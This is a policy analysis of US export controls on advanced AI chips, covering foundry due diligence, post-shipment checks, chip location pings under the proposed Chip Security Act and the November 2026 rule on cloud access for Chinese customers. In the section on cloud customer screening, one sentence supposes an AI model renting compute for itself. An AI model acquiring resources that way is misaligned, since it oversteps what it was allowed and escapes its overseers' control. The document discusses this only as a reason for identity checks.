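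The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere and for chips re-exported from a third country. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of a licence for a data centre at home than for one in Malaysia, which is odd if the concern is what Chinese companies do with compute. The testing requirement may partly explain this, since a laboratory in the United States can examine only chips that pass through the country.

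### Red flags, and a chip that turned up at Huawei

BIS's general list of red flags predates the chip controls and comes from ordinary trade. It includes a customer who declines installation or training that would normally come with the product, one who offers cash for something that buyers usually finance, and a freight company named as the final destination. Each can have an innocent explanation. A seller who cannot resolve a red flag through its own enquiries should ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence before the sale.

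In October 2023 BIS added red flags for foundries. Under Red Flag 19, a foundry should suspect any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (the fast stacked memory beside the processor in AI chips), whatever performance the customer claimed. The flag was meant to help foundries check designers' claims, but a designer could order silicon with fewer transistors and have another company package it.

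A year later the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a TSMC-made chip inside. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of American controls. The chip matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-machine maker Bitmain, so TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. It also told the US and Taiwanese authorities about the discovery. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

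Checking names against lists would have cleared Sophgo, which was not listed when it placed its orders and was a functioning company with its own products. The headquarters test would have shown that it was Chinese, but Chinese designers could lawfully order advanced chips from TSMC as long as the chips stayed under the performance limits. Screening therefore depended on how fast the chip was and who would end up with it, and TSMC relied largely on its customer for both facts. The problem was discovered only after the sale, when a laboratory opened a finished product.

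BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the foundry rule issued in January 2025, set the presumption that foundries and packagers now work under. The presumption covers any logic chip that is made with 16/14-nanometre or newer technology or uses non-planar transistors, including the processors in ordinary phones. The customer's word is no longer enough to overcome it. BIS explained that customers can misstate a chip's performance, that contracts may forbid foundries to analyse design files, and that performance is hard to judge from those files.

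BIS chose transistor count as the test because manufacturers can estimate it themselves. They multiply the area of each piece of silicon by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre, then add up the pieces in the package. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, a piece of 300 square millimetres counts as 27 billion transistors, which is under the basic limit of 30 billion. Two such pieces in one package count as 54 billion, which is over it. A foundry that sees only the single piece cannot tell which product it is making, so BIS wants to hear from whoever does the packaging. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

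The rule offered these ways to overcome the presumption, some of which the November 2026 rule has narrowed:

| Route | Whose word counts | Change in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted designer | A designer that BIS has approved, or an "authorised" one with headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries whose foundry reports on it | None |
| Packaging by the foundry | The foundry, if it packages the chip outside Macau and the D:5 countries and confirms the transistor count | Closed to designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil |
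| Packaging by an approved company | One of 24 packagers on BIS's list, which confirms the transistor count | Closed to the same designers |

The Korean trade journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains the loophole that the change is meant to close. A Chinese company could set up a front in South-East Asia, keep the transistor count under the limit and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make its AI chips. The foundry would have followed the rule, because the count would be accurate even though it doesn't show who is behind the order. For designers in the countries concerned, BIS has now made the identity of the real customer decisive.

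This also hurts honest designers. Samsung and five other Korean companies are on the list of approved packagers, and 이 reports that the closed routes mainly served smaller designers without approved status. A Singaporean designer of camera chips can still apply to BIS for approval, but a Chinese one cannot. BIS excludes designers with headquarters or parent companies in the D:5 countries because it reasons that they may be pressured to give foundries false information. A Chinese designer's foundry has to treat even a modest phone processor as a data centre chip and apply for a licence.

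The authorised status of designers in Taiwan and the partner countries was due to become temporary in April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed this to 31 December. After that date, a designer must have applied for approval to stay authorised, and its status lasts only 180 days from the application. BIS expected the extra time to add about 20 approved designers to the 33 it had named at the start, which included Nvidia, Apple and Boeing.

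### Refuse, apply or report

A seller that cannot resolve a doubt about a sale can ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence, but this helps only if the seller still wants the business. A seller that declines the order generally has no duty to tell anyone, and the buyer can try another supplier. Europe's duty to notify does not apply to an exporter that is merely uneasy.

Leybold, a German maker of vacuum pumps, went further than the law required. In the early 1990s it adopted a policy of putting non-proliferation ahead of sales. Its staff turned down doubtful orders even where the law allowed them, and passed suspicious enquiries to the German authorities. The company had supplied equipment that helped the nuclear programmes of Pakistan and Iraq, and the scandal grew after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors uncovered how much Iraq had bought from German firms. David Albright,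 who has traced nuclear procurement for decades, tells the company's story in *Peddling Peril* (2010).

These reports were valuable because buyers for secret programmes approach several suppliers, so a government that hears about the enquiries can recognise a buyer before a supplier agrees to sell. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's good-practice text also encourages companies to share information about illicit procurement attempts with their governments. But Leybold is only one company, and a recent scandal had given it a stronger reason to cooperate than most suppliers have. Its engineers also knew what a pump order for an enrichment plant looked like. Chip sellers have to rely on vaguer signs, so they will wrongly suspect more of their customers.

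Suppose a distributor has 10,000 customers, of whom 20 intend to divert the goods. Its screening catches 80 per cent of diverters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest customers, which would be quite good. It flags 16 of the 20 diverters and misses four, but it also flags 499 of the 9,980 honest customers. Only about 3 per cent of the 515 flagged customers are diverters.

This result is due more to the rarity of diverters than to any fault in the screening. If the screen caught every diverter but still flagged 5 per cent of other customers, the share of flagged customers who were diverters would rise only to about 4 per cent. Reducing false flags helps far more. A screen that caught 80 per cent of diverters and wrongly flagged only 0.5 per cent of honest customers would flag 66 customers, about a quarter of them diverters. Screening groups in which diverters are more common also helps. Among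 1,000 first-time buyers of large server orders in a high-risk country, 50 might be diverters. The original screen would then flag 40 diverters and about 48 honest buyers, so nearly half of those flagged would be diverters.

A duty to refuse every flagged customer would therefore turn away about 31 honest customers for each diverter. A duty to report every flag would give officials 515 files to read, only 16 of them on diverters, and sellers afraid of punishment for missing one would flag still more. So the sensible duty after a red flag is to investigate, as BIS already requires, and a reporting duty should begin only when the investigation fails to settle the matter. If the distributor's follow-up enquiries were as accurate as its first screen and independent of it, about 38 customers would remain under suspicion, 13 of them diverters. However, seven of the 20 diverters would now get through.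 In practice the number may be higher, since a front company with good forged papers is likely to pass both checks.

Governments can also require suppliers to report on customers they don't suspect of anything. Under the foundry rule, a foundry reports to BIS every quarter on its authorised designers, giving their contact details and the types and quantities of controlled chips they bought. It also fills in a vetting form for each designer, covering whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether it appears on a government list, and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. Any unresolved concern counts as a red flag. This is manageable because only a few foundries can make such chips. If thousands of server resellers had to file the same form every quarter, they would produce far more paperwork, most of it about honest customers.

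A duty to report large refused orders would be a lighter burden on resellers. It would also cover sellers that decline doubtful orders without telling anyone. BIS could then compare refusals across companies, which no single seller can do, and notice when a buyer refused by one distributor has since approached four others. It would have to read the reports with care, though, because if all five sellers refused the buyer for having no website, their reports would contain only one piece of evidence.

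## Checking goods and chips after a sale

Some diverters will pass any screening, so governments also make visits to check a small share of goods after delivery. BIS calls these visits post-shipment verifications. Its term "end-use checks" covers both these and the visits it makes before granting a licence.

### Who visits, and with whose permission

A BIS analyst picks a shipment from export records, and American officials arrange a visit with the buyer, its government or both. An export control officer, a BIS official posted abroad, then goes to the site to find the goods and see what the buyer does with them. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the three ratings. A check is favourable if the buyer is using the goods lawfully, unfavourable if there are signs of diversion or misuse, and unverified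 if the officer could not complete it, for example because the buyer refused access or had no office at its address.

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the year to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before a licence decision. Officers posted abroad did about 88 per cent of the checks, and other American officials, including agents who flew in from the United States, did the rest. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found in 2025 that staff whose main job is to help American companies sell abroad had done some firearms checks without guidance from BIS.

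According to a House bill reproduced on congress.wiki, the US had 11 export control officers abroad in 2025. That works out to nearly 150 checks per officer that year, or about three every working week, often across several countries. Congress has since paid for more officers.

An American officer has no legal power to enter a company's premises in another country, so both the host government and the buyer have to agree to the visit. Buyers have reasons to agree, since some have promised access in their end-user statements and most want to keep buying American goods.

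In China the visits take place under a 2004 understanding between the two governments. American officers send requests to China's Ministry of Commerce, which arranges the visits and sends its own officials along, so the buyer knows in advance that an inspector is coming. The ministry can also stop the checks by not arranging them, as it did for about two years from 2020. In October 2022 BIS announced that it would begin putting a company on its Unverified List if a government blocked a check for 60 days, and would begin moving the company to the Entity List after another 60 days. Checks in China resumed, and that December BIS took about two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List.

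The Unverified List is a milder measure than the Entity List. Exporters may not use licence exceptions to supply a company on it, and must get a signed statement from the company before shipping goods that need no licence. These restrictions matter to a company that orders American parts every month, but not to a front company that wanted one large delivery of servers and has already received it.

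BIS has not always imposed even these consequences. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed checks aimed at diversion to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Officers had rated 544 of 676 checks favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. BIS should have opened an investigative lead for every unfavourable check but did not for seven. Of the 94 parties with unverified checks, BIS never put 15 on its internal watch list and added another 19 only after the auditors asked about them. One company had not answered the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be. The officer recommended putting it on the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

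The auditors also objected that officers check less than 1 per cent of exported items. BIS replied, fairly, that most American exports, such as farm goods, are outside its jurisdiction or pose no security risk. But it also rejected the auditors' recommendation that it work out how many high-risk shipments it ought to check. As evidence that checks find problems, it pointed to the nearly 20 per cent of Russia-related checks that were not favourable. Analysts chose those shipments because they looked suspicious, so the percentage is a poor guide to how much diversion there is overall. The same applies to the State Department's checks on arms exports, under a third of which ended unfavourably in fiscal year 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. Estimating the overall rate would require checking some shipments picked at random.

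### Where a treaty sends the inspectors

Nuclear suppliers can rely on inspectors who do not work for any supplier's government. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspections of their nuclear material. The inspectors check a plant's records against their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. In countries that have accepted an additional protocol, inspectors can also visit other sites at short notice. These countries also report their exports of specially designed nuclear equipment, and the agency can ask the importing country to confirm that the equipment arrived.

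The Chemical Weapons Convention created a similar body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants that governments have declared. A member can also demand a "challenge" inspection of any site in another member's territory, though none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

| Goods | Who checks after the sale | Why the site must admit them | What a refusal can lead to |
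|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | IAEA | Safeguards agreement between the IAEA and the country | The IAEA's board reports the country to the UN Security Council |
| Chemicals covered by the convention | OPCW | Chemical Weapons Convention | Members suspend the country's rights or take the case to the UN |
| Biological agents | The supplier's government, if anyone | Nothing beyond the buyer's own promises; the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors | Loss of future supplies |
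| Wassenaar goods, including chips | The supplier's government, if anyone | Nothing beyond the buyer's own promises | Loss of future supplies |

The treaty inspections cover fewer goods than the control lists do. IAEA inspectors account for uranium but not for the ordinary valves and pumps on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list. However, a bomb programme also needs nuclear material, so someone who diverts the pumps still has to hide the material from the inspectors.

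Wassenaar goods have no international inspectors. No treaty forbids countries to own fast computers, so an inspector who found 10,000 AI chips in a data centre would have no treaty violation to report. The sale might have broken the supplier's national law, but other governments may not care whether it did. Unlike a pump or a drum of chemicals, though, an AI chip can respond to a message checking its location.

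### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to locate the chips under the draft act: facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chips themselves.

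Inspections can be efficient if the inspector chooses what to see. Suppose a data centre bought 2,000 servers and has passed 100 of them on to a barred buyer. An inspector who has the full list of serial numbers, and asks to see 60 of them picked at random, has about a 95 per cent chance of asking for at least one missing server. The operator could defeat the check by bringing the missing servers back for the day, so the inspector should come without warning. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 because it refers only to "periodic" audits. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, and the word does not rule out surprise visits, but it does not require them either, so the Commerce Department would have to require them in its regulations.

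An attestation is the company's signed statement that the chips are where they should be. Like an end-user statement, it will not stop a company from lying, so it is useful mainly as a list for inspectors to check against.

Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department decides which mechanism to require and has up to a year after the act becomes law to impose it. The mechanism must enable reliable verification of illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". If the department accepted attestations alone, the act could change very little. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also notes that the draft it examined did not settle what would happen to users who faked their signals.

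The act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, and the text could appear within days. The other two bills would stop sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months and tighten controls on chip-making equipment. In July, China's government had denounced the plan to add the bills, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

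### What a ping can show

In a location signal, or ping, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and times the reply. The chip signs the number with a built-in secret key before sending it back, which proves that this particular chip received the message.

Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the chip's reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. In general, the maximum distance is the signal's speed times the round-trip time, divided by two. Radio signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would assume the chip could be up to 1,500 km away.

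One way to check a chip's location is to time its answer to a landmark, a server whose position is known. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot make it travel faster than light, so *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favours this method over GPS, although GPS is more precise. The smuggler's best attack is to extract the chip's secret key and load it into another device near the landmark, which then answers in the chip's place. The method therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key.

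Whether a 1,000 km radius is precise enough depends on how far the landmark is from the places to be ruled out. Singapore is about 2,600 km from Shenzhen, so a chip that responds to a Singapore landmark in 10 milliseconds is not in Shenzhen. Hanoi is only about 800 km from Guangzhou, so the same response time to a landmark in Hanoi would not rule out Guangzhou. Even a 2-millisecond response, which gives a radius of 200 km, would not rule out a strip of southern China. Landmarks in several cities help, because the chip must lie within all the circles at once. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that accuracy is about 20 miles at best.

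A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a quick one. If a chip that should be in Malaysia takes 30 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore, it may be in Shenzhen, or it may be in Malaysia behind a slow network. Each extra millisecond of network delay adds 100 km to the radius of the circle in which the chip could be. A slow reply is a reason to investigate, like a red flag before a sale.

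A chip that does not respond to a ping may be unplugged in a smuggler's crate, but it may also be broken, in a warehouse or in a secure data centre with no internet connection. Suppose that 2 per cent of 100,000 tracked chips are offline at any time for ordinary reasons, and that smugglers have stolen another 1,000. About 3,000 chips would then fail to respond, and a regulator could not tell from one round of pings which 1,000 were stolen. Repeated rounds would help, since most of the other chips would come back online while the stolen ones stayed offline.

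A chip's location also does not show who is using it or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. A location check would return the same result in both cases. Such checks could therefore help enforce a ban on shipping chips to China, but they would not reveal a breach of the November 2026 control on data centres that rent compute to Chinese companies.

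In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), CSET compares the available methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It prefers pings backed by physical inspections, with the pings supplying leads for the inspectors. CSET expects this to make smuggling more expensive at a feasible cost, but warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. The warning seems right, because the method depends heavily on inspectors acting on those leads. BIS has had trouble following up the unfavourable results it already gets, and pings would give it many more.

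### Is it feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the act, told MIT Technology Review, in an article published on 12 November, that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America relays the reaction he described as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster's account is second-hand, and he said the representatives never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

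There is other evidence that the technology works. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, cites working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips and quotes Nvidia as calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop". Reuters reported in 2025 that Google already tracks its own AI chips across its data centres. But Google owns the chips and the buildings, and nobody there is trying to deceive the system. The industry's stronger point is that no one has run such a system on a very large number of chips whose owners might want to cheat.

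Companies have little reason to build a global system that no rule requires, so a rule that had to wait for proof that checks work at global scale would never take effect. To avoid this, CSET suggests that companies first choose their own methods and that BIS mandate the best ones after a trial period.

Nvidia has since started something like a trial itself. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 the company announced that neoclouds outside the United States (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) must use its free Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. The software estimates where chips are from server data and communication delays, and already covers more than 100,000 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to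 Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is still a small part of the millions of AI chips Nvidia has sold, and a smuggler who has taken servers out of a data centre is unlikely to install the software.

Tracking would also change what a chip designer can be held to know. US law forbids companies from servicing goods they know were exported illegally. At present, a designer can usually say it does not know where a chip went after the first sale. If the chip's response shows that it is in the wrong country, the designer can no longer claim this and has to stop supporting the chip. Designers may then prefer not to check, just as they may with customer checks before a sale. CSET therefore recommends that a BIS-certified third party run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also wants a single body to track where each chip should be, even after several resales, so that resellers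 do not have the duty to report missing chips.

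## Cloud providers: controlling access instead of shipment

A location check can show where a chip is but not who is using it. The cloud provider that runs the chip at least knows who pays the bill. Until November 2026, however, American export law required little of cloud providers. A data-centre operator in Malaysia could buy thousands of advanced AI chips and rent them to a Chinese company that would have needed a licence to buy even one, as long as the operator knew of no military purpose. A 2009 BIS opinion, written thirteen years before the first broad chip controls, made this possible.

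### Why renting out computing power was not an export

On 13 January 2009, BIS answered a letter asking how the export rules applied to companies that let customers store data or run programs on their computers. It said that supplying computing capacity in this way was not subject to its regulations. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) explains that the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. When a customer in Shanghai runs a simulation on a computer in Virginia, the computer stays in Virginia, and the customer receives only the results of its own program.

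The customer, however, may well be exporting. An aircraft maker that uploads controlled design files to a server abroad has sent them out of the country. Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) points out that the first two opinions on the subject from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the user of the service responsible for compliance. In November 2014 BIS (2014) considered software that customers use on the seller's servers without downloading it, and kept to its 2009 position. According to DeButts (2014), this completed the explanation of how companies selling software this way could serve foreign customers without export authorisation.

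The opinions dealt sensibly with the risk that secrets would leak through the cloud. With AI, though, the government wants to keep the computing power itself from certain buyers, and a remote customer gets almost all the benefit of it. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* reports that Chinese firms such as ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had "unfettered access" to AI chips abroad through cloud companies.

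It is also uncertain how far BIS can control cloud services under existing law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government power over exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, but does not explicitly mention remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that BIS can license and penalise. The House passed its version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November.

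Summaries of the bill differ on whether it would restrict remote access itself or only authorise the government to do so. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes a prohibition on foreign entities' remote access to controlled items without a licence. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill authorises such controls if the government determines that the use of an item could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. If Baker McKenzie is right, nothing would change for cloud customers until BIS wrote new rules.

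### Proposals to screen cloud customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that American cloud providers check their customers much as banks do. Providers would verify the identity of any customer whose use of AI chips passed a certain number of operations, keep records, watch for fraud and report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The government could then tell the provider to refuse service. Providers can already estimate a customer's operations from billing records, because they charge by the chip-hour. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours, which comes to at most about 2.6×10²⁴ operations.

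Egan and Heim wanted the government to review the threshold regularly, because developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. They also wanted providers to verify that each customer is a legitimate legal entity, in case an AI model tried to rent computers for itself.

In a December 2023 comment to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, mainly because they worried that American providers would lose business while China built up its own industry or rented elsewhere. They recommended barring only listed companies from large amounts of compute, and argued that the government could quickly extend the restriction if new AI models turned out to be dangerous. This approach depends on someone noticing the danger before too many customers have used the compute.

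*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives providers a broader part in enforcing AI law, comparable to that of airlines, which check passengers' identities and must sometimes refuse to let them board. It describes four roles. As securers, providers protect AI models from theft. As record keepers, they store data on how much compute each customer used. As verifiers, they check customers' claims, for example that a training run stayed below a legal limit. As enforcers, they restrict or end the access of customers who break the rules.

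Record keeping is the easiest of these to require, since billing departments already do much of it. Verification requires a provider to judge its customers' work, which creates a conflict of interest when the provider has a stake in that work. Heim and colleagues observe that the most advanced AI research takes place at the largest cloud companies or in partnership with them. They want the rules to cover a company's internal use of its own chips too, but a company can't independently verify its own AI laboratory, so government inspectors or outside auditors would have to do it.

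The US government took up some of these ideas. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require American cloud providers to report when foreigners used their services to train powerful AI models. On 29 January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required providers to run an identification programme for foreign customers and report certain training runs. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a report would have contained the customer's name and address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses.

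The training reports covered large models that could help with "malicious cyber-enabled activity", such as attacks that overload a website. Lu objects that the proposal did not explain how to determine what a model could do. A provider can count the operations used to train a model, but it cannot tell from that count whether the model writes good malware.

President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction to report foreign training runs. Lu, writing later that year, still refers to the proposal as a draft. The proposal also implemented an order on malicious cyber activity that Trump signed at the end of his first term, and the revocation did not affect that order. Commerce could probably still finish the identification programme on that basis. The programme would be useful against crime as well as foreign armies, because the police could find out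 who had rented a server used in an attack.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

Section 744.24 of the export regulations, which BIS added in November 2026, controls cloud access indirectly. A company needs a licence for the chips that go into the data centre, not for the rental contract. BIS could therefore act without waiting for the Remote Access Security Act.

A supplier first checks whether the section covers its goods. It covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. US export law ordinarily doesn't apply to foreign-made products with only a small share of American parts. Morrison Foerster notes that this exception does not apply here, so a server built in Asia remains under the rule however little of its value is American.

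The supplier then considers its customer's customers. As in the earlier example of the 2,000 servers, it needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. This includes indirect access, such as a Chinese company renting through a reseller in Dubai, if the supplier knows about the arrangement.

It is less clear whether to add together the compute that separate customers rent. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in the same data centre. Together they have about 15.8 million TPP, which is over the limit, but each alone is far below it. BIS refers to compute for "companies" in its summary of the rule, but for "an entity" in its detailed description of the new section. A cautious operator will add the start-ups together. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold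 and the method of aggregation before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

Compute at several sites counts together if the data centres are "linked", meaning that their operators have networked them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. A provider with 500 H100s for Chinese customers in Johor and 500 in Jakarta is over the limit if the two sites are linked, but otherwise may be under it. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and some will presumably do so to stay under the limit.

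Because a change of use counts as a transfer, a data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence before it starts supplying Chinese companies above the limit, even if it was not a party to the original export. BIS reviews applications case by case, with no presumption of denial.

The exempt recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees, can use many chips. Without the exemption, a Chinese online shop could need a licence to serve its customers in Europe. But the exemption depends on how the tenant uses the chips. A social media company could rent 5,000 chips for recommendations and use half to train a language model, and the provider might not notice.

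### The 90-day deadline and other objections

Data centres that already supplied large amounts of compute to Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. After that, they "face future export restrictions".

This is an unusual penalty, and it may reflect a legal difficulty. A data centre that bought its chips a year ago and still serves the same tenants is exporting nothing and has not changed how it uses the chips, so it is hard to see what BIS would be licensing. BIS can, however, make it difficult for the data centre to buy more chips. That is a serious threat to a cloud company that needs the newest chips every year or two, but a smaller one to a company that plans to run its present servers until they wear out.

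The 2009 opinion also weakens BIS's contestable claims about earlier deployments for Chinese customers. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US export controls did not previously bar data centres from offering remote access to customers in countries that could not receive the chips themselves. The providers relied on a position that BIS had published and later reaffirmed, so it would be unfair to punish them for renting out computers while it stood. This argument does not protect providers that lied about their customers to get the chips, or that knew of a military use.

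Others object to how the government made the rule. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that Commerce relied on the 2018 act to issue the 132-page text without first asking for comments. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written outside BIS. This does not make the rule invalid, but BIS staff now have to interpret and enforce a text they did not write.

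Data centres inside the United States may be the largest remaining gap. The new requirement covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not apply when Nvidia sells a chip to a provider in Virginia. Under the 2009 opinion, renting that chip to a Chinese company over the internet is not an export either. Wiley notes that the rule narrows BIS's old position without fully reversing it. Washington has more power over a provider in Virginia than over one in Johor, but it would probably need the Remote Access Security Act, or a new reading of existing law, to require a licence for the rental itself.

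### How much compute is 12,000,000 TPP?

An H100 performs nearly 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it about 15,800 TPP. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s. Nvidia's later B200 is rated at about 36,000 TPP, so about 330 of them reach it.

To find out how large a model a customer could train at the limit, we divide 12,000,000 by 16 to get the speed on 16-bit numbers, which is 750,000 trillion, or 7.5×10¹⁷, operations per second. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so chips running at full speed would perform about 5.8×10²⁴ operations. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. At 35 per cent of their top speed, they would perform about 2×10²⁴ operations.

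Biden's executive order initially set the reporting threshold for training runs at 10²⁶ operations. A customer at the new limit would need about 12 years to reach that threshold. But companies can train useful models with much less computation. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 made for China. With 760 such chips, the same run would take about five months. So a Chinese company willing to wait could still train a model like V3 in a foreign data centre without a licence, though the limit would make the largest models impractical.

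TPP measures speed, whereas Egan and Heim wanted a threshold based on total operations. The difference matters for long contracts. A company that rents 10,000 H100s for one day exceeds the limit but performs only about 3×10²³ operations at the same utilisation, while one that rents 750 H100s for three years stays below the limit and performs about 80 times as many. A speed limit is probably easier to apply to chip sales, because the seller can ask how many chips the Chinese tenants will have but cannot know how long they will stay. A cloud provider already counts the hours, so it could easily check a second limit on total operations.

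Ordinary crime needs far less compute than this. A fraud ring that downloads a free AI model and runs it on one server with eight H100s to write messages to victims uses about 1 per cent of the limit. It consumes fewer than 6,000 chip-hours in a month, while a customer with 760 chips consumes 1.6 million in 90 days. The fraudsters may not rent chips at all, since they can subscribe to a finished model that another company runs. Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their definition of compute providers. The rule also covers only companies from embargoed countries, so it would not apply to a ring in Romania or Ohio even if the ring used thousands of chips.

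Lowering the threshold would not help much, because the size of an account is poor evidence that its owner is a criminal. A limit low enough to cover the fraud ring's eight chips would also cover university laboratories and small software companies. Governments can still require providers to identify small customers and act on complaints.

### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues examined what compute providers could find out without reading their customers' data. At a minimum, providers have billing information and basic technical data on how their hardware runs. This is probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference (running a finished model for users) and to estimate how much compute each job uses.

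Training a large model and serving one to the public usually look different from outside. Training keeps the same group of chips busy for weeks, and the chips exchange results at regular intervals. When a model serves the public, the load rises and falls with the time of day. A customer could try to hide a training run by adding pauses and meaningless traffic, which would slow it somewhat. Heim and colleagues consider it an open problem to classify workloads reliably despite such evasion.

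| Information | How the provider gets it | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address and payment | The customer opens an account | Who claims to be renting | Whether the customer is a front |
| Number of chips and hours | Billing | How much compute the customer uses | What the compute is for |
| Activity of the chips and traffic between them | Running the hardware | Whether the work resembles training or inference | Which model it is and what data it uses |
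| Traffic to and from the internet | Running the network | Where data go, and some attacks on other computers | The content of encrypted messages |
| Code, data and model weights | Only if the customer leaves them readable | Nearly everything about the work | Nothing, but customers can prevent access |

Customers can quite effectively prevent their cloud provider from seeing their data and programs. Lu describes how Microsoft, Amazon and Google let customers encrypt data and keep the keys. All three also offer confidential computing, in which a program runs in an isolated part of the hardware that the cloud operator cannot read. Banks use this to protect their clients' accounts, and a weapons laboratory could use it in the same way. The provider would still know how many chips the laboratory had rented and for how long.

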